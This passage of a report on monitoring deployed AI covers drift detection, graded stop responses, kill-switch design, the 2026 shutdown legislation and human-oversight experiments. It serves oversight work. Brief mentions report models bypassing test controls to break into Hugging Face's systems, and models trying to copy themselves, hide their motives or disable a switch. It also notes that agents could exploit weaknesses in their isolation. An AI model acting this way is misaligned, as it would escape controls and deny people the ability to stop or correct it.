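Neither measure shows whether the model has become worse, because its inputs can drift without harm and its decisions can become wrong even when the inputs stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for testing separately for changes in the data and losses in performance.

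### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement is more than k standard deviations from its mean, with k usually 3. For 400 decisions at an error rate of 1 per cent, the mean number of errors is 4 and the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 1.99. The upper limit is therefore 9.97, so the insurer's alarm goes off at 10 errors.

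The chart judges each week alone, so eight errors followed by nine count for nothing. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum (CUSUM) that carries small excesses forward:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and the allowance k now lies between the normal and harmful weekly averages. If those averages are 4 and 8, the insurer can set k at 6 and raise the alarm when S reaches 7. In the series below, an update doubles the true error rate from week 5.

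| Week | Errors, x_t | S_{t−1} + x_t − 6 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 (alarm) |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

The control chart would raise no alarm in any of the ten weeks, because no count reaches 10. On average, this CUSUM takes 4.1 weeks to detect a rise to 2 per cent, slightly longer than the chart's 3.5, but it raises a false alarm only once in about 860 weeks instead of once in 128. Fifty such CUSUMs would produce a false alarm in about 6 per cent of weeks. This is close to the rate with the Bonferroni correction, but the detection delay is less than half as long.

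A CUSUM can be slower to react to a sudden failure. If S is zero and there are 12 errors in a week, S rises only to 6, whereas the chart raises an alarm immediately. The insurer can use both if it allows for the extra false alarms.

In medicine, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses a CUSUM to detect a lasting fall in a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using one to monitor how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades another system's work. More disagreement may mean that the grader, the system it grades or the mix of patients has changed.

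The insurer has the same difficulty because the staff who recheck decisions may become stricter over time. To detect this, the insurer can slip old files with settled verdicts into the weekly sample. If staff start to judge those files differently, the measurement has drifted.

### Tests that allow a look every day

An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If a manager checks the results every day and acts on the first bad one, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends monitoring deployed models with tests that stay valid when results are checked repeatedly. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains one family of these tests in terms of betting.

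A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off when nothing has changed, however often anyone checks.

For yes-or-no errors, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the factor that multiplies the wealth after each case:

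(r / p0)^Y × ((1 − r) / (1 − p0))^(1 − Y)

Y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, p0 is the normal error rate, and r is the rate the gambler bets on. With p0 at 1 per cent and r at 2 per cent, each error doubles the wealth and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.99. A week with eight errors in 400 decisions multiplies the wealth by 4.8, so three such weeks raise it from 1 to above 100. The test requires only that the chance of an error, given everything so far, never exceeds p0 while the system is sound, so errors need not be independent.

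The simple version is slow to detect a change that follows a long normal period. A normal week with four errors multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.29, so almost nothing is left after 20 such weeks. If the error rate then doubles, the gambler needs about 19 weeks to win back the losses and reach 100.

The insurer can fix this by keeping part of the stake for later. Suppose it reserves 1/(t × (t + 1)) of the stake for a new gambler who starts in each week t. These shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds for the total wealth. The gambler who starts in week 21 has only 1/462 of the stake but no losses to recover, and takes about seven weeks to reach 100.

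Liu and colleagues refine this idea with a method that also chooses the size of the bets automatically. In tests on artificial data and corrupted images, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier betting methods when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. They also prove that, under such a guarantee, the detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change. In simulations in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), restarting likewise shortened the delay and kept false alarms at the intended level.

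The insurer has to decide which guarantee it wants. A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average but will raise one eventually. The betting test limits the chance of even one false alarm over the system's whole life, but it takes longer to detect a real change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes a compromise that limits the chance of a false alarm within a stated period, such as a year. For a weekly recheck that leads only to an investigation, the CUSUM seems the better choice. The betting test's stricter guarantee suits an alarm that automatically halts the claims model.

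### Late outcomes and decisions that shape the data

The calculations so far assume that the insurer learns of errors within the week, but outcomes often arrive much later. A bank that predicts whether customers will default within 12 months must wait 12 months to check, which is why du Pisanie and colleagues value drift measures as an early sign. If appeals take three months, an alarm that counts successful appeals will come about 13 weeks later than calculated. In the earlier example, a bad update used up the insurer's spare allowance in six and a half weeks, so this alarm would come too late.

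Outcomes that arrive late also make recent decisions look better than they are. Last month's refusals have led to few successful appeals partly because many customers have not yet appealed. The insurer should compare groups of decisions at the same age, for example by counting the appeals that succeed within 90 days of each refusal.

A system's decisions can also distort the evidence used to monitor it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When the model predicts a high risk, a doctor may arrange a follow-up appointment that prevents the return, which makes the prediction look wrong.

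In simulations, a CUSUM that ignored this effect detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, but was one of the slowest methods in some other settings. The corrected versions either weight each outcome by how likely the patient was to receive the treatment given, or check whether predictions are overconfident for any group of patients. The second approach was consistently the most powerful of those that allowed for the effect, but its result is harder to interpret than a simple accuracy figure.

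The claims model similarly affects the record of its own errors. The insurer learns of a wrong refusal only if the customer appeals, and it rarely hears about a claim it should not have paid.

Random rechecks avoid this bias because the choice of files does not depend on what customers do. The recheck rate can differ between types of claim. If staff recheck one in ten small claims and one in two large ones, they can estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the errors found in small claims by ten and those found in large claims by two. Finding ten errors in each group gives an estimate of about 120 errors, about 100 of them in small claims.

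### A baseline that moves

Every drift measure compares the present with a reference period, but an adaptive system is supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that exchanged answers to questions, some with answers that changed over time. A control chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned. A chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps avoided these alarms but could miss a slow decline, because the limits moved with it.

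Helm and colleagues prove that such a chart can detect a lasting jump only while its window still contains data from before the jump. Once the window contains only later data, the chance of an alarm is no higher than the normal false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a moving reference has the same weakness. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

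Suppose the claims model's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 1 to 2.2 per cent over a year. If the insurer compares each week's error count with the average of the previous 12 weeks, the expected count is only about 0.6 above that average, while chance typically moves the weekly count by two or three. A CUSUM with k fixed at 6 starts to climb steadily once the error rate passes 1.5 per cent, after five months.

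The insurer can largely avoid the dilemma by using a fixed limit for some indicators and a moving baseline for others. The limit on wrong refusals comes from the board's risk tolerance, so it should stay the same when the model changes. A moving baseline is more suitable for the mix of claims or the tools an agent uses, which may change for good reasons. Someone should approve each new baseline and keep the old one for comparison.

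The same problem arises when a company approves updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer whose proposed versions gradually got worse. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 when each version was judged only against the last approved one, but ended at 0.779 when each was judged against the first version.

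In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. Because the first version was weak, comparing proposed versions only with it let the later declines through, and sensitivity ended at 0.749. Comparing them with the last approved version gave 0.801. Testing each proposed version against every approved version worked well in both simulations, with final sensitivities of 0.778 and 0.799. The insurer should therefore keep its first version as a reference and add every later version it approves. Even this rule performed poorly when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the versions kept shifting.

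### Detecting drift in agents

An agent's work consists of many linked steps, so the insurer must first decide what to count. Xie recommends scoring each completed interaction, for example by whether a human had to correct it, and applying a change detector to the series of scores. The scores can also track errors for one group of customers or how often the agent refuses a request.

Before releasing an update, the insurer can run a fixed set of old claims through both versions. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

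D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. Suppose that, out of 1,000 old claims, the new version refuses 30 that the old one would have paid and pays 30 that the old one would have refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, so the PSI is zero, but D is 6 per cent and staff have 60 files to examine. Some of these differences may be random, and running the old version twice would show how many to expect by chance. D does not detect changes in wording, such as a refusal letter that no longer explains how to appeal.

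Monitoring can work at large scale without staff reading users' messages. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that compares structured summaries of requests in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some features of the summaries were related to user satisfaction, but the system does not yet connect drift with measures of how well the product works.

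How often to check depends on how fast agents drift, and there is little evidence on that. *Agent Drift* (2026) simulated 847 workflows and found detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, after which the decline accelerated. An agent that handled 5,000 claims in a 40-hour week would reach 73 in about 35 minutes. Because the figure comes from a simulation, the insurer cannot use it to predict how its own agent will behave. It is still a good reason to check tool calls and refusals daily during the first weeks, when the first rechecks are not yet complete and an automatic count takes little effort.

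## Engineering analysis: designing stops and escalation

An alarm is useful only if the insurer has decided what to do when it goes off. A full halt of the claims model is expensive, and managers with no milder option will tend to delay it. The insurer therefore needs to prepare several responses in advance.

### Graded responses, from extra checks to a full halt

The responses below run from the one that leaves the model most freedom to the one that leaves it none.

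| Response | Example at the insurer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| More checking | A second handler examines every recommended refusal | Staff time, and a second handler who does not know the first verdict |
| Lower limits on volume or authority | The model may recommend at most 250 refusals a week, none above €2,000 | Software outside the model that enforces the limit, and people to take the other claims |
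| Human approval of each action | Handlers confirm payments as well as refusals | Enough time per case and the authority to say no |
| Return to an earlier version | Last month's model, with its instructions and memory | A stored copy of every part that changed |
| A simple rule in place of the model | Pay claims under €500 and send the rest to handlers | A rule that staff have written and tested beforehand |
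| Full halt | Handlers process all 5,000 claims | Trained staff, or a plan for the queue |

A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrong refusals. After the supplier's update, about 11 a week got past handlers who missed three in ten errors. If a second handler also missed three in ten, independently of the first, about three a week would get through. Checking 600 refusals a week a second time, at 15 minutes each, would take 150 hours, or nearly four full-time staff. The actual reduction would be smaller, because two handlers tend to miss the same plausible errors.

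Limits work only if the model cannot bypass them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives a fuller account. The NCSC advises organisations to write down the "red lines" an agent must not cross, but not to rely on written instructions alone. An agent may take an instruction too literally, or lose it during a long task when software compresses earlier conversation. The insurer should therefore program the cap of 250 refusals into the system that receives the recommendations.

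The NCSC also distinguishes between agents that need a person's approval for every action, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that work without human review. If the insurer moved the claims model to full approval, checking 5,000 recommendations a week at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or more than ten full-time staff. With only five reviewers, they will approve claims without reading them.

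Returning to an earlier version can cost less than that, but restoring the old model is not enough if its memory, instructions or tools have changed too. The supplier may since have withdrawn the old model, or the insurer may have changed its policy terms. A hasty return can also do harm, as when the trading firm Knight Capital increased its losses in 2012 by removing new code.

A simple rule is often a good fallback. For example, paying every claim under €500 loses some money to invalid claims but never wrongly refuses a claimant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks because the alternatives may carry less risk.

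A full halt depends on having enough staff to process claims without the model. If each claim then takes an hour, 5,000 claims a week require 125 full-time handlers, which costs €200,000 a week at €40 an hour. An insurer that let most of its handlers go after installing the model no longer has this fallback, even if its documents still list it.

### When a stop should be automatic

Software can stop a system within seconds but will also stop it for false alarms. A person can check the alarm first, but any harm continues during the check. Let q be the chance that an alarm is true, h the harm per minute, d the minutes a person needs, and C the loss from a needless stop.

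If software stops the system at once, the organisation loses C whenever the alarm is false, which is an expected cost of (1 − q) × C. If it waits for a person, it suffers h × d of harm whenever the alarm is true, which is an expected cost of q × h × d. The cost of stopping a system that really is faulty arises either way and drops out of the comparison. An automatic stop is therefore better when:

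q × h × d > (1 − q) × C

If an alarm has a 30% chance of being real (q = 0.3), a person takes 20 minutes to decide (d = 20) and a needless stop costs €200,000 (C), the expected cost of stopping needlessly is 0.7 × €200,000 = €140,000. For a payment agent that would lose €50,000 a minute, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × €50,000 × 20 = €300,000, so software should stop it. For a claims model that would lose €100 a minute, the expected cost of waiting is only €600, so a person should decide. The two options have the same expected cost when the loss is about €23,300 a minute.

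Harmful changes are rare, so q can be as low as 0.3 even for a good alarm. The alarm at 10 errors in 400 rechecks goes off in 28 per cent of weeks when the error rate has doubled and in 0.78 per cent of normal weeks. Only 30 per cent of the alarms are true if the error rate is doubled in one week out of 85. The €100 a minute corresponds to 87 wrongful refusals in a 40-hour week at about €2,760 each, including the harm to customers.

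The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Harm accumulates at a steady rate, and the organisation can express it in money.
- The automatic stop takes effect immediately and completely.
- A person always responds within d minutes and then judges correctly.
- A needless stop costs C however long it lasts.

The result depends most on the assumption that the person judges alarms correctly. If the person dismisses one true alarm in five, and the next check comes 40 working hours later, the average delay rises from 20 minutes to 500. An automatic full halt then becomes worthwhile when the harm reaches about €930 a minute, instead of €23,300. The formula also treats irreversible harm, such as a death, as a sum of money, so a fixed limit is safer for harm of that kind.

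C depends on which response the insurer chooses. If the model merely stops recommending refusals, handlers might spend 15 extra minutes on each of 500 claims, which costs €5,000 a week. With C at €5,000 and the claims model's figure of €100 a minute, waiting is worthwhile only if a person will respond within about two hours (0.7 × 5,000 / (0.3 × 100) = 117 minutes). Holding back refusal letters for an afternoon costs even less. If that costs under about €860, software should hold them back immediately, even when a person could respond in 20 minutes.

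So the insurer can automate the cheap, reversible steps and leave the expensive ones to people. Similarly, the NCSC's Dave Chismon recommends estimating the risk of each cyber defence action and automating the least risky ones, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He adds that researchers still need better ways to prove that an apparently low-risk action is in fact low-risk.

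### A stop criterion written out in full

A stop criterion has to be clear enough to leave little room for argument when it is applied. The criterion below uses the insurer's two indicators and the safety margin on its error limit.

| Element | Stop criterion for the claims model |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Wrong recommendations in a sample of 100 refusals, and planted errors that handlers catch out of 20 |
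| Threshold | 10 or more wrong, or 6 to 9 wrong with fewer than 18 planted errors caught, or fewer than 12 caught in any case |
| Time window | One week, and a single bad week is enough |
| Data source | The blind re-examination and the log of planted claims, due by 14:00 on Friday. A missing result counts as a breach |
| Owner | Head of claims |
| Action | The model stops recommending refusals, handlers decide those claims unaided, and unsent refusal letters stay in the mailing system until a handler has reviewed them |
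| Deadline | 90 minutes after the alert |
| Who may overrule it | The chief operating officer and chief risk officer together, in writing, for one working day |
| Test for restart | At most 12 wrong among 300 recommended refusals of old claims with settled verdicts, plus a separate test on the kind of claim that caused the stop |

If the model is sound (3 per cent of refusals wrong) and handlers catch 90 per cent of errors, chance alone triggers this criterion about once every 37 weeks. At €5,000 a stop, these false stops cost about €7,000 a year. A corrected model with 3 per cent of refusals wrong passes the 300-claim test 88 per cent of the time, while one still at 6 per cent passes about 8 per cent of the time. These pass rates hold only if the model has not trained on the test claims.

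Without the rule on missing results, the model would keep running if a log broke or a report was late, and a manager under pressure would have a reason not to follow up on the missing figures.

The escalation ladder sets out who must act and by when:

| Time on Friday | What happens if nobody has settled the alert |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The mailing system holds all unsent refusal letters, and the head of claims receives the alert |
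| 14:30 | The alert goes to the chief risk officer |
| 15:00 | The alert goes to the chief operating officer |
| 15:30 | Software withdraws the model's ability to recommend refusals |

Anyone on the escalation ladder can stop the model alone, but two people must agree to keep it running. This guards against a manager wrongly dismissing a true alarm. The timer keeps running after someone marks the alert as read. Gulf News reports that OpenAI has a comparable rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

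The 90 minutes fall within the two hours when waiting is worthwhile. The insurer could wait longer because the mailing system is already holding the letters, but a short escalation ladder protects customers if that hold fails. The head of claims still has until noon on Monday to explain the count, and the model stays restricted in the meantime.

### Why stopping a process may not stop its effects

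A stop often doesn't take full effect, though the calculation assumed that it does. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, just as it may not stop the refusal letters waiting in the mailing system. Staff must therefore find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Changes to customer records also remain until someone corrects them.

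A deliberate delay between instruction and effect makes human intervention much easier. If payments wait 30 minutes before they leave, a person who needs 20 minutes to respond to an alarm can still recall everything the payment agent has issued since the alarm. The insurer then no longer needs an automatic full halt for that agent, although it still needs a reliable way to hold the queue. The delay also makes every correct payment arrive half an hour later.

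Other copies of the system may also keep running after one is stopped. A busy system usually runs as several identical processes, and the software that manages them may restart any that stop. A test copy may have access to live data. A supplier can stop the model on its own servers but not copies that other organisations run independently.

An agent's passwords and access keys may still work after its main process has stopped, so another process can use them. If the agent shares a key with the insurer's website, staff will hesitate to cancel it because that would also take down the website. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials that expire as soon as practicable. It counts every credential an agent can reach as part of the "blast radius", the range of systems that a malfunction could affect. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’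 is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular also recommends expiring credentials. If a key lasts 15 minutes, an agent that staff have overlooked soon loses its access unless something renews the key.

Stopping the model can also affect the services that depend on it. The insurer's payment software may expect a recommendation for every claim. If it treats a missing recommendation as a refusal, it would reject every new claim while the model is halted. The designers must therefore specify what each connected service does when it receives no answer.

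For these reasons, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that this may take more than stopping its process. They may also need to restrict its network access quickly and cut the connection between the agent and the servers that run its model. At the insurer, a sensible order would be:

1. Cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.
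2. Cancel its credentials and hold the outgoing letters and payments.
3. Stop all its processes, along with the software that would restart them.
4. List everything it has done since the last known good point, and sort the list into actions to cancel, correct or leave alone.

Staff should save the agent's memory and logs before anyone restarts or deletes it, since they may need them to find the cause.

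The claims model is in a safe state once no unreviewed refusal can reach a customer, waiting claims have gone to handlers, and every connected service has a defined way to operate without it. For other systems, an instant halt can be dangerous. A trading agent may have bought shares but not yet made the offsetting sale, and a program that moves records between databases may have deleted the old copy before writing the new one. Such systems need a way to complete or reverse the current step before they stop.

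### Testing the stop itself

A stop that nobody has used may fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired password or a telephone number that belongs to a former employee. In a simple technical test, staff feed an invented claim into the system, trigger the stop, and measure the time until the last letter, payment or change to a record. Measuring only until the process ends would be wrong, because its effects may continue afterwards.

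People need drills as well. Some should be unannounced, including when the head of claims is on holiday. In others, everyone should ignore the alert to see whether the default stop works at 15:30. Handlers should also occasionally work a day without the model to check whether they can still cope with the load. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It also recommends regularly checking the barriers that isolate an agent, because agents could find and exploit weaknesses in them.

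A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If the stop works in all 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 successes in a row. The insurer can run the technical test automatically every day and reach that number in two months, but it cannot stage 59 drills with senior managers. The reliability of the human part of the ladder will therefore remain less certain, which is another reason for a default stop.

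Drills also measure d, the time managers take to respond. If managers expected to respond in 20 minutes but take 60, an automatic full halt becomes worthwhile at a loss of about €7,800 a minute rather than €23,300.

### The dispute over general "kill switches"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had bypassed their controls and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Lawmakers in several places then proposed giving governments the power to shut down dangerous AI. None of the three main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

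In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to a company if it offers others a system that took over $100 million of computing power to develop and earns at least $500 million a year from that system. The company would have to be able to stop the system's output, suspend particular users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures. The company could appeal, but the order would remain in force during the appeal, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

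According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January. If Congress does not, the bill lapses. In September, senators announced a separate bill with an "emergency button".

The House bill has a gap because it excludes incidents that happen during "structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company could argue that the bill does not permit an order after a similar attack, even if the attack damaged real systems.

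California has so far only recommended emergency shutdown measures. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. The report from the study came out on 16 November. It proposes a power to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill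 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These measures need new legislation, and legislators return on 7 December.

In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers as a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the Clement-Jones amendment, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them abroad (TechRadar, *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*). By October, ministers were likely to add AI provisions to the bill, but Collins (2026)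 reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that these would focus on reporting incidents.

In a TechRadar opinion piece, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large firms run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. The executive adds that recent incidents came from faulty configuration, which a shutdown power would not have prevented, and that firms should instead be able to cancel one agent's access without affecting other systems. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide. Rebholz's company sells tools for tracking agents, so it has an interest in controlling agents individually. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that advanced models may resist being switched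 off and reports that developers have already caught models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch.

Supporters reply that no law now ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, a point made in a statement that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published with the bill. The bill also addresses part of the critics' case by directing officials to consider slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving its users to a backup or earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. The required capabilities include suspending a single account, which is much like the targeted cut-off recommended in the TechRadar article. As for prevention, a stop is meant to shorten an incident, which matters because a faulty configuration does more damage the longer an agent can exploit it.

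The risk that a model will resist shutdown is a reason to keep the switch, and every credential it uses, out of the model's reach, rather than to have no switch. The critics' strongest point is that an order to a developer cannot stop a model that others have already downloaded and run on their own machines. Neither American proposal solves that problem.

The House bill would not cover the insurer, because it uses its model only for its own claims, but it might cover the insurer's supplier. A shutdown order to the supplier would then force a full halt on the insurer. The supplier would have to tell its users about the order only "to the extent practicable", so the insurer's fallback has to be able to start without notice.

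## Experiments: how well people supervise and interrupt AI

The insurer's calculations depend heavily on c, the share of the model's errors that handlers catch. Experiments can measure this share well because researchers choose which recommendations are wrong and count how often people correct them.

### Professionals who receive wrong or biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs. One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers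 told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent discrimination. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

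Yet the participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject even good advice from a machine algorithm aversion. A biased system can therefore influence decisions even when its supervisors often overrule it. If the insurer's handlers overrule many refusals, that does not prove that they overrule the mistaken ones.

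People trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in each group chose to consult the AI.

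If the sound suggestions helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three flawed cases and averaged about 28 points there. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from a lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

People can be misled by an AI's labels even when they see the results of their own decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients and immediately learned whether each patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians still treated 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others,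 a difference of 0.91 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but participants rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 instead of zero. They received complete and immediate feedback, whereas a claims handler who confirms a wrong refusal may never learn that it was wrong.

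Agents are harder to supervise because there is more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent on three tasks at once. On one task, working out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, person and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In a later study with 12 participants, a new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The samples are very small, but the results are a reason not to judge a review screen by how quickly or confidently people use it.

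People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task in which participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both samples rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

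This reveals a weakness in the insurer's KCI. Handlers who overruled every refusal would catch all 20 planted errors and score perfectly, even though the insurer would then pay every invalid claim. The insurer should therefore also plant correct recommendations and count how many of these the handlers overrule.

### What earlier research found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the first descriptions of automation bias to aviation and cites a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of it. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when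 it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. This suggests that giving bad advice is more harmful than withholding good advice.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The better of the two was sometimes the AI, so this result does not mean that AI made people worse at the task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, describes a study in which GPT-4 did well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic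 reasoning. An organisation that adds a human reviewer therefore cannot assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both.

### Alarms that people stop answering

People respond less to alarms that are often false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others responded to all alarms or none.

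Matching delays the response to real problems because people ignore true alarms along with false ones. If harmful changes are as rare as assumed earlier, only about 30 per cent of the insurer's alarms set at 10 errors in 400 rechecks are true. If the head of claims acted on only that share of alarms, the weekly chance of a response to a doubled error rate would fall from 28 to about 8 per cent, and the average delay would grow from three and a half weeks to 12.

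With the two-stage plan, in which staff recheck another 1,600 decisions before they raise the alarm, about 94 per cent of alarms would be true. Even if the head of claims acted on just 94 per cent of them, the delay would be only 2.3 weeks. The extra rechecks thus also make people more likely to act on the alarm. But a single alarm may not teach anyone to act on alarms only as often as they are true, because it would go off only about once in 90 weeks. Staff who watch 50 indicators and see a false alarm in about a third of weeks are more likely to learn this habit.

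Hospitals have long had this problem, known as alarm fatigue. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote patient monitoring, reports that more than 70 per cent of alerts often need no action, and that large numbers of alarms lead staff to override more of them and respond later.

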